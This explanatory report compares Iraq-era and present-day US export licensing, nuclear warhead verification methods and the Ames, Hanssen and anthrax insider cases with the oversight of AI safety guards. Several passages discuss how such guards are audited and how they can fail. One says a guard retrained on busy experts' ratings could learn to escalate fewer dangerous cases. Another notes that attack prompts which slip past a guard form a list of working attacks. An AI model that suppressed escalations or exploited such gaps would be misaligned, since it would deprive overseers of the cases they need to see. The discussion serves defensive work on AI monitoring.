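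GAO had no evidence that the exports had helped any country build a bomb. In a memo quoted in the Los Angeles Times article *Iraq Used American-Built Plant to Develop A-Arms*, the White House went further and denied that American technology had contributed "in any significant way" to Iraq's military capabilities. That conclusion suited the administration, which had approved many of the sales. But personal computers were easy to buy elsewhere, so blocking these licenses might have delayed Iraq very little.

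### What analysts knew in 1989

By 1989 American intelligence agencies presumed that Iraq wanted the ability to make nuclear explosives. FAS's *Early Western Assessments* says Iraq was buying nuclear-related equipment it had no immediate need for, at least sometimes through front companies.

The agencies knew much less about where the work was happening. The Joint Atomic Energy Intelligence Committee (JAEIC), which advised the head of US intelligence, briefed Congress on this after the war (*Talking points for briefing to House Energy and Commerce Committee*, 1991). In 1989 and 1990 the agencies knew of only two Iraqi nuclear sites, a research center near Baghdad and a phosphate mine that also produced uranium. During the war they identified several more suspected sites, including one for centrifuges, fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium.

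In November 1989 a formal intelligence estimate concluded that Iraq could probably develop a nuclear device by the mid-to-late 1990s with foreign help. The Energy Department, which had the weapons experts, and the State Department's intelligence bureau dissented because they were less worried. They thought the late 1990s was the earliest possible date, even with help. The chairman of the intelligence committee thought the first direct evidence that Iraq was designing a weapon came in early 1990, when investigators at London's Heathrow airport caught Iraq trying to obtain capacitors well suited to firing a bomb's detonators.

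A general warning like the November estimate was hard to use in licensing. An officer reviewing an application to export a computer needed to know whether the particular Iraqi factory buying it was dangerous. When the government approved the 23 computer licenses, it had identified only the Iraqi Atomic Energy Commission as a sensitive buyer. A State Department official told GAO that licensing officials didn't know the enrichment programs existed.

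Other warnings were more specific. The Los Angeles Times reported that in June 1989 intelligence agencies told senior officials that Matrix Churchill, a company near Cleveland, was a front in Iraq's arms-buying network. An officer could have used that name, provided someone added it to the lists that the licensing computers searched. GAO's *Export Controls* (1994), testimony to Congress on the whole licensing system, found that Commerce and State had left many suspicious names off these lists, including those of companies that intelligence reports had already identified as spreading weapons technology or diverting goods.

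In at least one case the warning came from the seller. The Wisconsin Project's *Testimony* recounts that the manufacturer Consarc told the Commerce Department in 1989 that it planned to sell Iraq high-performance furnaces that could aid a nuclear program. Commerce gave the company mistaken advice. The White House stopped the shipment when the furnaces were already in their crates. By then the United States and its allies had dropped their export controls on that type of furnace.

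### Missing knowledge and trade policy

If officials had known more, they would probably have denied some of the licenses. GAO's figures allow a rough test. Of the 410 nuclear-related applications for Iraq, 89 came from buyers that GAO classed as sensitive, and Commerce approved 31 of them:

31 ÷ 89 ≈ 35 percent for sensitive buyers

(253 − 31) ÷ (410 − 89) = 222 ÷ 321 ≈ 69 percent for everyone else

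Sensitive buyers thus got approval about half as often. Recognizing a dangerous buyer may have had a larger effect than this, because GAO's sensitive group includes some state enterprises that officials didn't suspect at the time. But sensitive buyers may have asked for more dangerous goods, which would make the effect look larger than it was.

Recognizing a sensitive buyer had less effect on licensing when the government wanted good relations with the buyer's country. Commerce approved 82 percent of applications involving sensitive buyers in Israel, compared with 90 percent of all nuclear-related applications. Licensing officials mostly knew who the Israeli buyers were and approved the sales anyway.

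US policy was to oppose Iraqi nuclear weapons but support harmless trade, to improve relations and help Iraq rebuild after its war with Iran. According to The Texas Observer (1992), officials including the national security adviser, Brent Scowcroft, concluded, as the Reagan administration had, that expanding trade was the best way to improve relations. When the government released the list of licenses after the Gulf War, an official told the Los Angeles Times (1991) that the sales were legal and "a reflection of this nation's foreign policy".

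The law also gave Commerce few grounds for refusing sales to Iraq. The State Department took Iraq off its list of countries supporting terrorism in 1982, which removed many of the controls on sales to its military. National security controls applied to a list of mostly Communist countries that didn't include Iraq. Commerce officials told GAO that they had no legal basis for denying Iraq most strategic goods unless they believed it would pass them on to one of those countries. An expert who correctly saw a military use for a radio or a computer would often have had no rule for blocking the sale.

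Sending more cases to other departments might not, on its own, have stopped many more sales. Commerce sent the State Department 63 of the Iraq applications for foreign policy review, and State recommended approving 58. GAO also examined the roughly 100 computer licenses, for all countries, that should have gone to Energy but did not. After comparing them with similar cases that Energy had reviewed, GAO judged that seven might have gone on to the interagency subgroup, which might have denied two. This evidence is incomplete because the other listed goods were harder to assess.

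The strongest evidence that the government did not simply lack knowledge dates from July 19, 1990, two weeks before the invasion of Kuwait, when State Department specialists sent Secretary of State James Baker a memo recommending stricter controls. According to the Los Angeles Times (1992), an initial review had found 73 licenses for goods sent to Iraqi facilities that were "probably proliferation related", including 17 for bacteria. Those 73 were nearly a tenth of all the licenses approved since 1985. Arrests and seizures earlier that year helped the specialists, but they seem to have found the cases fairly quickly once someone asked them to look. Until then the government had little interest in asking, because the answer would have interfered with a policy it liked.

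### Recognizing controlled goods at the border

A license controls only what an honest exporter ships. Customs officers have to catch the goods that exporters have described falsely or never applied to export, and they usually have to judge from a shipping form and a crate. The National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Energy Department responsible for nuclear weapons, runs courses for them called commodity identification training, mostly in other countries. Officers learn what controlled goods look like, what they are made of and which specifications make them dangerous. The courses are meant to teach officers when to hold a shipment and call a specialist, which is roughly what the Energy Department's courses taught archive reviewers.

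Appearance helps most with distinctive equipment. Maraging steel, a very strong alloy used in enriching uranium, looks like any other steel, so an officer needs either an accurate label or a handheld device that measures the metal's composition. Identifying the material isn't enough for some goods, such as the controlled fibers on the Nuclear Referral List. Fibers of the same family are used in tennis rackets and fishing poles, so the officer has to compare the fiber's strength with the limit in the rules.

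Nobody seems to have published a good test of whether the training works. Counting the officers who attend doesn't show what they catch. A better test would hide controlled parts among ordinary ones and compare trained officers with untrained ones.

US embassy inspections in the early 1990s give some evidence of what happens without the training. Embassy staff visited foreign buyers to check that they were reliable or were using American goods as promised, but GAO found that the staff typically didn't know how a buyer might divert the goods to nuclear work. Commerce often didn't tell them why it wanted the inspection or what conditions the license set, so they had as little information as the Oak Ridge staff. Of 47 inspections of buyers on Energy's watch list in fiscal 1991 and 1992, 35 ended favorably. An inspector who doesn't know what misuse looks like will tend to report that everything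 is fine, though some of those buyers surely had honest uses for the goods.

Inspections before a sale are also rare. BIS's *Annual Report to Congress* for fiscal 2025 counts 54, about one for every 565 applications. BIS made another 1,786 checks after the goods had shipped.

### The caseload in 2025

BIS processed 24,782 license applications in 2013 and 37,943 in 2023, according to GAO. The branch that reviews them barely grew, with 217 funded positions in fiscal 2013 and 218 in fiscal 2024. Using the 2024 staffing for 2023, the caseload was

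24,782 ÷ 217 ≈ 114 applications per position in 2013

37,943 ÷ 218 ≈ 174 applications per position in 2023

If each person worked 1,800 hours a year and only reviewed applications, the time available for each application fell from about 16 hours to about 10. The actual time was lower because some positions were vacant and only some of these people were licensing officers, since the same branch also writes regulations and negotiates with other countries.

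In 2025 BIS processed only about 30,500 applications, and the average processing time rose to 62 days, from 60 in 2024 and 38 in 2023. BIS points out that 62 days is well under the 90-day legal benchmark and that a 43-day government shutdown slowed its work. According to a July 2026 letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), the delays are partly due to the Commerce Department's loss of roughly 20 percent of its staff. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS export controls 2025 year review and 2026 mid year update* (2026), a law firm's summary, also describes significant turnover at BIS.

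If the licensing branch also lost 20 percent of its people, it had about 174 left, and each handled about 175 applications in 2025, almost exactly as many as in 2023. In that case, BIS processed a fifth fewer applications because it had lost a fifth of its licensing staff.

The queue also grew. On average, the number of open applications is roughly the number processed in a year, multiplied by the average days each one takes and divided by 365:

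2023: 37,943 × 38 ÷ 365 ≈ 3,950

2025: 30,500 × 62 ÷ 365 ≈ 5,180

The 62-day average for 2025 is probably too low because it leaves out applications that BIS hasn't finished, including any that have been stuck for a year. This may explain part of the gap between the official average and what exporters report. In *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process*, a survey by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, 56 percent of companies reported average waits of more than 180 days, and a third reported more than 300. Only 31 companies gave substantive answers, and those with the worst delays had the most reason to reply. The US-China Business Council's *Stagnated US export licensing regime eroding competitiveness with China industry survey* (2026) describes some applications as pending for one to two years.

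As with Iraq, policy accounts for some of what looks like a shortage of experts, and more licensing officers would do little for an application that the leadership doesn't want to decide. BIS paused many reviews in early February 2025. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Bombarded With Questions Export Licensing Backlog Amid Policy Review* (2025) quotes an industry official with more than two decades of experience as saying, "I've never seen them stop like this." Licenses for computer chips going to allies such as Canada and Japan took an average of 76 days in the first half of the year, according to industry data in Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department* (2026). Marine Link reported that some staff accused the bureau's head, Jeffrey Kessler, of micromanaging. BIS presents its caution as an achievement, saying that it ended the previous administration's "rubber-stamping"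 and granted only 16 new licenses to companies on its main blacklist in the last nine months of 2025, whereas the Biden administration had granted over 2,100.

The experts who remain don't always get the information they need. GAO found that BIS keeps its background reports on foreign buyers on a classified website that few reviewers at Defense and Energy can open. Energy's reviewers sometimes don't know that a report exists. Some reviewers have recommended denying an application just to start a formal dispute, which obliges the agencies to share more of what they know. Defense officials also said that BIS had removed conditions from seven licenses after the agencies had agreed on them. BIS acknowledged doing so for five, saying the conditions were redundant or didn't apply to the sale. The officials discovered the changes only when they looked up the old licenses as precedents for new ones.

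In June 2026, Meeks proposed an amendment in the House of Representatives that would require licensing officers with relevant expertise to play "an essential role" in reviewing certain applications (Meeks, 2026). The proposal implies that not everyone trusts that these officers already play this role.

### Experts don't scale with the traffic

An AI guard seems to escape only part of this problem, because a company can run more copies of it as traffic grows but can't copy the experts who label difficult examples, hear appeals from blocked users and update the guard's rules.

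If a guard reads 100 million requests a day and refuses 0.05 percent of them, the rate that *Constitutional Classifiers++* reported in real use, it refuses 50,000 a day. If users appeal one refusal in a hundred, the company needs 25 experts to settle the 500 daily appeals, assuming each can settle 20 a day. With ten times the traffic, it would need 250. Renting the extra computers might take a few weeks, but finding and vetting another 225 virologists could take years, and each would be another possible insider threat. Other models can draft training examples and sort the simple appeals, so each expert can cover more traffic, but experts would still have to handle the appeals in which the rule itself may be wrong.

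If the team stays at 25, it can spend a tenth of the time on each appeal, let the queue grow by 4,500 a day, or arrange to see fewer cases. The last option is the most tempting because it leaves no visible backlog. The Energy Department chose it in the 1980s, and Commerce's officers gradually learned to stop sending even some of the cases Energy wanted. A guard could learn the same habit if its developers retrain it on experts' ratings of whether each escalation was worth their time, since busy experts will give low ratings to cases they would have wanted to see in a quieter month.

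GAO recommended that Commerce and Energy regularly report the licenses they had approved without wider review, so that other agencies could identify the ones they should have seen. An AI developer could likewise have its experts spend some of their time reviewing exchanges that the guard never escalated. Because dangerous requests are rare, the experts would learn more from exchanges on risky subjects that fell just short of the guard's threshold than from a random sample.

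## Warhead inspections that hide what the detector measures

An inspector checking a nuclear warhead has to decide whether it is real without learning its design. The detector therefore measures secret information that the inspector is not allowed to see, whereas an export licensing officer may read everything in an application.

If a treaty required countries to dismantle warheads, a country might dismantle a dummy and keep the real warhead, so inspectors would want to examine the object closely. But the design is a military secret, and many argue that the Non-Proliferation Treaty bars nuclear-armed states from revealing it. Treaties between the United States and Russia mostly avoided this problem by counting missiles, submarines and bombers.

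New START, which limited American and Russian long-range weapons, expired in February 2026. No state has yet tried to confirm that warheads were dismantled under an agreement with another state, according to *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier* (Kowitt, Moore and colleagues, 2026). The evidence for the inspection methods therefore comes from exercises, laboratory tests and simulations.

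### A detector that shows only a light

An information barrier measures something secret, compares the result with a standard inside a closed box, and shows the inspector only pass or fail. *The United Kingdom-Norway initiative* (Norway and the United Kingdom, 2010) describes one that the two countries designed together. A detector records the gamma rays from a sealed container, and software checks whether their energies match the declared material. The box shows a green light if they match and a red light if the material is missing or there is too little of it. It then deletes the measurements.

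Some barriers check attributes, which are general properties a warhead should have, such as containing plutonium. In August 2000, American scientists at Los Alamos showed Russian officials a machine that checked six attributes of plutonium and showed only yes-or-no results, according to Yan and Glaser's *The Challenge of Nuclear Warhead Verification For Arms Control and Disarmament*. An attribute machine handles secret measurements briefly but stores no secret between inspections, and inspectors can test it on unclassified material. However, a host who knows the agreed thresholds also knows exactly which fakes would pass, as Glaser, Barak and Goldston point out in *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*. The machine also can't tell one type of warhead from another.

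Other systems record a template, a fingerprint usually based on radiation, from a reference warhead that both sides accept as real, and compare later warheads with it. Template systems are harder to cheat, and one built at Oak Ridge told apart 16 types of weapons and components in a blind test. But the fingerprint is secret, so someone has to protect it for as long as inspections continue.

*Physical Public Templates for Nuclear Warhead Verification* (Glaser, Barak and colleagues, 2020) describes an American system whose template has just 16 numbers, which its design never lets inspectors see. Glaser and colleagues propose storing the numbers as holes in punched cards, so that a mask laid over a card could reveal one chosen feature and hide the rest. The host could then show more as trust grew.

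### Why neither side trusts the box

The host needs to check that the box won't leak the secret, and the inspector needs to check that the green light is genuine. Specialists call the first check certification and the second authentication. Each check makes the other harder. The host usually keeps the box before an inspection and could tamper with it then. If the inspector took the box home afterward to examine it thoroughly, the host would worry that it still held secret information.

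Britain and Norway tried to get around this by designing the box jointly and building it from ordinary modules. Inspectors could ask the host to swap a module and take the removed one away to examine. After an inspection, they could still check every module except the one that had processed the data, which is probably the one they would most want to open.

Modern chips make the problem worse because they contain millions of parts too small to check individually. Kowitt and colleagues built a barrier with no digital parts. It has about 500 ordinary electrical components, each large enough to X-ray or cut open, and only 15 carry the raw signal. The barrier counts neutrons in two agreed time windows, and the inspector sees only the counts. In a test with uranium plates, enriched uranium stood in for the genuine item and depleted uranium for a fake. The ratio of the two counts was 0.372 for enriched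 uranium and 0.482 for depleted uranium, a gap of about six times the measurement error.

To guard against tampering, they suggest that the inspectors supply n copies of the device and the host destroys all but two of them to check what is inside. They put the chance that a malicious substitution goes undetected at

p = 2 ÷ [n(n − 1)]

With ten copies, the chance that two altered copies are the two left over is about 2 percent. A single altered copy would be left over with probability 2/n, or 20 percent for ten copies, so the lower figure applies only if a cheat needs two altered copies. The method also doesn't cover the detector, the cables or the neutron source, which someone would have to check separately.

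### The mock inspection in Norway

Britain and Norway tested their barrier in a mock inspection in June 2009. Norway played Torland, a nuclear-armed country that had promised to dismantle ten bombs. Britain played Luvania, a country without nuclear weapons that sent inspectors to follow one bomb through dismantlement. A radioactive cobalt source stood in for the plutonium, so the exercise put no real secrets at risk.

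The inspectors gave up their phones and watches and took notes on numbered pads, which the hosts read before releasing. They used the barrier four times, and each time it confirmed the declared material. They reported high confidence that the object had not been swapped at any point in the process. The hosts were satisfied that no secrets had escaped.

Several problems gave good reason for less confidence. Some seals peeled off the painted walls. The inspectors sometimes outnumbered the hosts, so some inspectors could have taken measurements unsupervised. The hosts supplied the equipment used in the secure area, and nobody authenticated it during the exercise. The hosts also realized that individually harmless answers could together reveal a secret.

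More fundamentally, the green light showed only that the container held the declared type of material, not that the object was the declared bomb. Norway and the United Kingdom call this the initialization problem, and they did not solve it. The hosts provided documents about the bomb's history, but documents from the inspected party are weak evidence unless measurements support them.

Inspectors' confidence is a poor measure of how well an inspection works. Norway and the United Kingdom acknowledge that both teams felt confident "despite obvious weaknesses" in the technology, the procedures and the hosts' security. The teams had also become friendlier as the work went on. *Security Theater in Future Arms Control Regimes* (2020) warns about measures that seem protective but hardly hinder a determined cheat. It was written by specialists in finding security flaws, who say they often find such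 measures in nuclear safeguards. In a US-UK exercise in 2010 and 2011, participants' trust in the process proved easy to disrupt, according to FAS's *Human Factors in Verifying Warhead Dismantlement*.

### Keeping the secret out of the measurement

Glaser, Barak and Goldston wanted an inspection that never measured the secret, so that the machine would hold no secret information. They borrowed an idea from cryptography called the zero-knowledge proof, which convinces someone that a claim is true without revealing anything else.

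They explain the idea with marbles. Alice has two bags with equal numbers of marbles and wants to prove this to Bob without telling him the number. She prepares ten pairs of buckets and puts the same large random number of marbles in both buckets of each pair. Bob chooses nine pairs and counts the marbles in each bucket. If they all match, he can be fairly confident about the tenth pair, because he would miss a single rigged pair only one time in ten. Alice then empties one bag into each of the two remaining buckets, and Bob counts the totals. If the totals match, the bags held equal numbers. But Bob doesn't know how many marbles the buckets started with, so he can't work out how many came from the bags.

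The version they published in Nature, *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014), uses neutrons in place of marbles. A beam of neutrons passing through a warhead leaves a kind of shadow picture on the detectors behind it, and this picture is secret. The host works out in private what the picture of the reference warhead looks like and preloads each detector with its negative. If N_max is the count with nothing in the beam and N_ref is the count behind the reference warhead, the preload is N_max − N_ref. The inspection then adds N_item, the count behind the object under test:

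(N_max − N_ref) + N_item = N_max, if N_item = N_ref

A genuine warhead thus produces the same count everywhere, as if the beam had passed through empty air. The random variation in the counts reveals nothing about the warhead either, because in the ideal case the amount of variation depends only on N_max.

The host could still cheat by pairing a fake warhead with a preload made to match it, so the inspector decides at the last moment which set of detectors goes with which object. With one reference warhead and one fake, the host has a 50 percent chance in each round of getting the pairing it needs. The chance of getting it five times in a row is about 3 percent, which fits the 95 percent confidence after five rounds that Glaser (2015) gives in a Los Alamos presentation.

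### The test with metal cubes

In *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016) tried the method on patterns of aluminum and steel cubes hidden under a hood. They placed seven tubes of gel behind the cubes. The gel was filled with tiny droplets, some of which turn into visible bubbles when neutrons strike. A tube keeps its bubbles, so the host can preload it, and it has no electronics for either side to tamper with. The researchers repeated each measurement ten times and added up the results, aiming for 1,191 bubbles per tube.

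They summarized the difference from a flat result as

T = Σ (N − N_max)² ÷ (2N_max + N_ref)

where N is the final count in a tube and the sum runs over all seven tubes. The P-value is the chance that a genuine object would give a T at least this large.

| Object under the hood | T | P-value |
|---|---|---|
| Same pattern as the reference | 6.60 | 0.474 |
| Pattern swapped left to right | 453.35 | below 10⁻¹⁶ |
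| One steel cube added | 132.72 | below 10⁻¹⁶ |
| One steel cube removed | 87.80 | about 3 × 10⁻¹⁶ |
| One steel cube replaced with aluminum | 17.88 | 0.013 |

The test easily caught three of the four fakes. The aluminum substitution would fail if the parties rejected anything with a P-value below 0.05 but pass with a limit of 0.01. The lower limit protects honest hosts, since a limit of 0.05 would wrongly reject one genuine object in 20. Philippe and colleagues suggest repeating the test in borderline cases.

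They also calculated the odds for a host who presents one genuine reference warhead and n − 1 fakes, each with a preload to match. If β is the chance that a mismatched pair passes, the host escapes with a probability of at most

1/n + β(1 − 1/n)

For ten objects and a β of 10 percent, this comes to 19 percent. A second independent round would bring it below 4 percent.

This experiment tested the principle on simple objects, from one direction and at one neutron energy, and used no nuclear material. Princeton University (2016) listed open questions, including how to confirm the reference warhead, how to look after the preloaded detectors, and whether a country would consider it safe to let anyone aim neutrons at a real weapon.

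### What a failed test gives away

A genuine match reveals nothing, but a mismatch reveals part of the preload, which is a negative of the secret image. Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues describe an extreme case in *Zero Knowledge Protocol*, a Sandia National Laboratories critique of the 2014 proposal. If the neutron source never switches on, the inspector sees the entire preload. A slight misalignment would leak much less, but the same error repeated over many inspections could gradually reveal the design.

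Philippe and colleagues see an advantage in this, because a host who cheats risks exposing secrets. But an honest host with a badly aligned machine runs the same risk. The risk also makes the equipment hard to test, because inspectors will want to see it reject a fake before they trust it. Marleau and colleagues suggest pooling the counts without recording which detector each came from, although they aren't sure that even the spread of the pooled counts would be safe to show.

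They were more enthusiastic about the inspector's last-minute choice, which would work with almost any detector. But it proves only that the objects match one another, so identical empty containers would pass. Someone still has to supply a real warhead for comparison, perhaps by picking one at random from a deployed missile, and keep track of it afterward. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) proposes a cryptographic system for exchanging data on warheads and tracking them, as an addition to other inspection methods.

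Measurements that each give only one number can still leak a design if the inspector collects enough of them. *Physical cryptographic verification of nuclear warheads* (2016) introduced a method from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that works this way. Radiation passes through the warhead and then a foil whose composition only the host knows, and each measurement gives one number. In *Reconstructions of Single Pixel X-Ray Transforms with Applications in Nuclear-Disarmament Verification*, Fichtlscherer, Kemp and Brandt (2026) simulated part of this method and reconstructed simple symmetrical objects from 1,030 such readings, even with 1 percent noise. They left out the secret foil and assumed that they already knew where the center of the object was, so they haven't broken the full method. But they showed that a small output protects a secret only if the number of measurements is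 also limited.

### Inspectors from nuclear-armed states

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons, faces a version of the initialization problem. Judging whether a design or component belongs to a bomb requires weapons knowledge, and most people who have it come from countries with nuclear weapons.

The IAEA needed help from those countries to evaluate what it found in Iraq, according to NonProArchive's *South Africa* (2023). The same account said the agency might need outside experts again in South Africa, which was believed to have built six nuclear devices. South Africa said it had already destroyed the weapon components, drawings and software. The agency had never before had to verify the dismantlement of nuclear explosives.

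These cases don't show clearly how much relying on foreign experts harmed trust. Iraq had no control over the inspectors' nationality or equipment, according to *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament*, whose author, Kelley, took part in the inspections in Iraq, South Africa and Libya. Iraq may therefore have accepted the inspectors without trusting them. South Africa cooperated, and the Arms Control Association's *Lessons Learned From Denuclearizing States* quotes IAEA officials who praised the access it gave them. But South Africa had chosen to give up its weapons, so its goodwill may have had little to do with who the inspectors were.

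The threat to independence is easier to see. An expert on loan from a government may share that government's interest in the result, and colleagues without the same knowledge can't easily check the expert's judgment. The problem came up again in June 2026, when the United States and Iran were negotiating a peace plan and disagreed about whether Iran had accepted inspections. Experts told Defense One (2026) that the IAEA would have enough technical expertise only if American nuclear security professionals took part. Iran would then have to accept a verdict that depended partly on experts from the country it was negotiating with.

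Participants in the work by Britain and Norway thought that countries without nuclear weapons would be vital to winning wide trust in an inspection. They could help check seals, cameras and the movement of containers, which takes no knowledge of weapon design. But their role in deciding whether the first object was a real warhead remained unclear.

### Checking an AI guard from outside

An AI guard that tells a user only "blocked" resembles a barrier with a red light. The comparison supports keeping the output small and limiting how often someone can probe the guard. A developer could slow down or review accounts that keep testing the same boundary, just as a treaty could cap the number of measurements.

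The zero-knowledge work also raises the question of whether the guard needs to store the secret. To catch copies of a particular dangerous file, it can store a hash, a short code computed from the file that can't practically be turned back into it. A thief who stole the guard would get only the hash. This works for exact copies, but changing a single word gives an entirely different hash. A thief could also easily recover a short secret, such as a number, by hashing every possible value. Most dangerous requests come in new wording, so the guard would still need some hazard knowledge to recognize them.

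The warhead methods seem most useful for outside checks, although applying them to AI is my inference. Suppose a developer says its guard catches 95 percent of dangerous prompts but can't show anyone the training examples. After the developer freezes the guard, an auditor could test it on 200 dangerous prompts drawn at random from a large pool that the developer hasn't seen. If the guard's true catch rate were 90 percent, it would have less than a 1 percent chance of catching 190 or more of them. The auditor would also need to test harmless prompts, because a guard that blocks everything would catch every dangerous prompt. Recording a hash of the guard beforehand would help show that the tested version was the one in use, provided the auditor could also check the developer's servers.

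The prompts that got through would be a list of working attacks, so the auditor could publish only the totals, much as Marleau and colleagues would pool the counts. The auditor could then give the individual failures to the developer to fix.

The pool of prompts is the equivalent of the reference warhead. If the developer wrote it, a high score might show only that the guard catches the kinds of prompts the developer already thought of. An independent pool needs independent experts, and for nuclear weapons these mostly work for governments. This is one reason Anthropic turned to the US nuclear weapons agency and tested its classifier on synthetic prompts. Auditors without hazard knowledge could still draw prompts from the pool, confirm which guard was running and count the results, but they would have to trust someone else's judgment that the prompts were dangerous.

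## Spies and suspects inside the units that look for threats

An inspector can sometimes check a warhead without learning its design, but a person looking for leaks usually has to know what might have leaked. Counterintelligence officers, who try to find and stop foreign spies, need to know which foreign officials secretly work for the officers' side. They often also know which colleagues are under suspicion. A spy among them can give away both, and from 1985 to 1991 the CIA and the FBI each had such a spy.

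### Aldrich Ames at the CIA

In September 1983 the CIA put Aldrich Ames in charge of a counterintelligence branch for its Soviet operations. He judged whether the agency's Soviet sources were genuine and whether anyone had exposed them. The job let him see every CIA operation worldwide that involved Soviet intelligence officers, as well as the agency's plans against the KGB, the main Soviet intelligence service.

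According to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *An Assessment of the Aldrich H. Ames Espionage Case* (1994), Ames began spying in April 1985 because he was worried about his debts. He asked the KGB for $50,000 and described two or three Soviets who had offered to work for the CIA. The CIA thought these volunteers were KGB plants, so he considered the information worthless. In June he handed over five to seven pounds of documents that identified more than ten of the most valuable CIA and FBI sources. He did this partly to protect himself, since these sources were the most likely to learn that he was spying and tell the CIA.

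The CIA lost virtually all its sources against the Soviet Union, and the Soviet authorities executed ten of them. Ames later admitted giving away information on more than a hundred Soviet and East European cases. The FBI arrested him in February 1994, nearly nine years after he started spying.

At first the CIA had another suspect. Edward Lee Howard, a former employee whom it had trained for Moscow and then fired, had also sold secrets to the KGB. In 1988 the agency counted 16 sources lost in 1985 and 1986. Howard certainly knew about three of them and might have known about seven more:

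16 − 3 − 7 = 6

Howard couldn't have betrayed the other six. By the end of 1985, the division that ran the Soviet sources had realized that his betrayal didn't explain all the losses. But investigators spent years on other theories, including intercepted communications, careless sources and a Marine guard who might have let the KGB into the Moscow embassy. The KGB encouraged such theories. It knew from Ames which of its own people were working for the CIA, so it told them false stories about why others had been arrested and let them pass the stories on to the CIA.

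In October 1986, the CIA set up a team of four people to look for the cause. It didn't require any of them to have training in investigation or finance. Managers thought a small team was less likely to alert a spy.

### The warning signs about Ames

Ames drank heavily, once left a briefcase of secret papers on a New York subway train, and later left top secret equipment unsecured in his office. When he worked in Rome from 1986 to 1989, he routinely carried shopping bags full of classified documents out of the office. A subordinate there suspected he was hiding meetings with a Soviet official. She searched the office database and concluded that he was, but told no senior manager. Ames never received an official reprimand in 31 years at the agency. Most of the incidents never reached his file, so each new supervisor knew little about what had happened before.

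Ames's spending was even harder to miss. In 1989 he paid $540,000 in cash for a house, on a salary of less than $70,000. That November a colleague who knew that Ames's wife didn't come from a rich family reported him. By January 1990 the only investigator on the case had found three large cash transactions, but he then left for a two-month training course and nobody replaced him. When he came back, his superiors gave him other leads to follow. The investigator had recently spent a year on another employee whose unexplained money turned out to be a spouse's inheritance, which may have made Ames's story about wealthy in-laws easier to believe.

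Ames kept getting sensitive work while he was under suspicion. In October 1990 he moved to the CIA's Counterintelligence Center, where he could identify virtually every double agent the United States controlled. His new managers knew about the doubts about him but thought they could handle the risk. A year later he was back in the Soviet division, studying the KGB.

The search improved in 1991, when two FBI agents joined two CIA officers to work on it full time. They listed 198 employees who had access to the lost cases and chose 29 for closer attention. In 1992 they obtained Ames's bank records and found that the dates of many deposits matched those of his meetings with a Soviet diplomat. Ames had reported some of those meetings, describing them as an attempt to recruit the diplomat.

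### Robert Hanssen at the FBI

Robert Hanssen joined the FBI in 1976 and began spying for the Soviet Union three years later. He stopped and restarted several times before the FBI arrested him in February 2001, two months before he had to retire. He worked mostly in Soviet counterintelligence. *A Review of the FBI's Performance* (2003), by the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General, found that he betrayed dozens of human sources, at least three of whom the Soviet Union executed. Two of these were KGB officers whom Ames had already named, so the two spies confirmed each other's information.

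The papers Hanssen gave the KGB included a review of whether Soviet agents had penetrated the FBI, so the KGB could read what the FBI had worked out about spies inside the bureau. *A Review of FBI Security Programs* (2002), by the Commission for Review of FBI Security Programs, quotes the document's cover sheet, which limited access to people with a strict need to know.

From 1995, Hanssen worked at the State Department as the FBI's liaison. The job took a few hours a day and nobody supervised him, but he had a computer connected to the FBI's case files. He ran thousands of searches for secrets he had no need to know. He also looked up his own name, his home address and the places where he exchanged packages with the Russians, to check whether the FBI suspected him. The system could record who had searched for what, but the FBI reviewed those records only after someone accused an employee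 of wrongdoing.

In 1999 Hanssen came across the FBI's search for a Russian spy, who was Hanssen himself. The investigators had meant to keep the case out of the FBI's computer system, but staff had uploaded many of the documents by mistake. Within a day Hanssen knew the name of their suspect, an innocent CIA officer.

The inspector general thought the FBI's initial decision to suspect a CIA officer was understandable, given what the bureau knew. But a long investigation found no conclusive evidence against him, and the team still became more convinced of his guilt. He sometimes behaved oddly, and the investigators believed that an objective and scientific process had singled him out. They sent the Justice Department a 70-page report that treated his guilt as certain, although several senior FBI managers had serious doubts. Some information suggested that the spy worked at the FBI, but the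 bureau never opened even a preliminary inquiry into any of its own employees. It identified Hanssen as the spy only in late 2000, after receiving new information, and later exonerated the CIA officer.

An earlier inquiry had failed for lack of records. In 1986 the FBI learned that the KGB had arrested the bureau's two best Soviet sources, and it formed a task force to find out why. Document controls were so poor that the task force couldn't determine who had seen the documents on the two cases. It reported, accurately, that there was no evidence of a Soviet spy in the FBI, but the finding was worthless because the task force had investigated nobody.

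Hanssen also gave innocent explanations for suspicious behavior, and the FBI accepted them. In 1992 he broke into colleagues' computers and then reported it himself, saying he wanted to demonstrate weak security. Later the FBI's technicians found password-breaking software on his machine, and he said he had needed it to connect a color printer.

### The anthrax letters

The third case is less certain because no court tested the accusation. In the autumn of 2001, someone mailed letters containing anthrax to American senators and news organizations, killing five people and sickening 17. The Justice Department's *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010) concluded that Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the Army's main biodefense laboratory, had sent them and had acted alone. Ivins had helped the investigation by supplying samples to the FBI's reference collection. If the conclusion is right, investigators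 were taking evidence from the culprit. The department treated the way he submitted the samples as a sign of guilt. He killed himself in July 2008, before prosecutors could charge him.

The FBI asked for an independent review of its science. The National Academies' *Science Alone Does Not Establish Source of Anthrax Used in 2001 Mailings* (2011) reports that genetic similarities were consistent with the FBI's view that the anthrax came from a batch Ivins kept. It also reports that the FBI had not fully explored other explanations and that its data did not rule out other sources. The reviewers made no finding on anyone's guilt and saw no classified material. Their conclusion weakens one part of the case against Ivins, but the Justice Department also relied on other evidence, including his unusual hours in the laboratory just before the mailings and things he later said and wrote.

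The investigation had earlier focused on Steven Hatfill, another scientist who had worked at the same laboratory. By August 2002 the public knew that the FBI was interested in him. Investigators eventually ruled him out because he had never had access to the rooms that held the batch. Good records of who could enter those rooms helped an innocent man, although such records are usually described as a way to catch the guilty.

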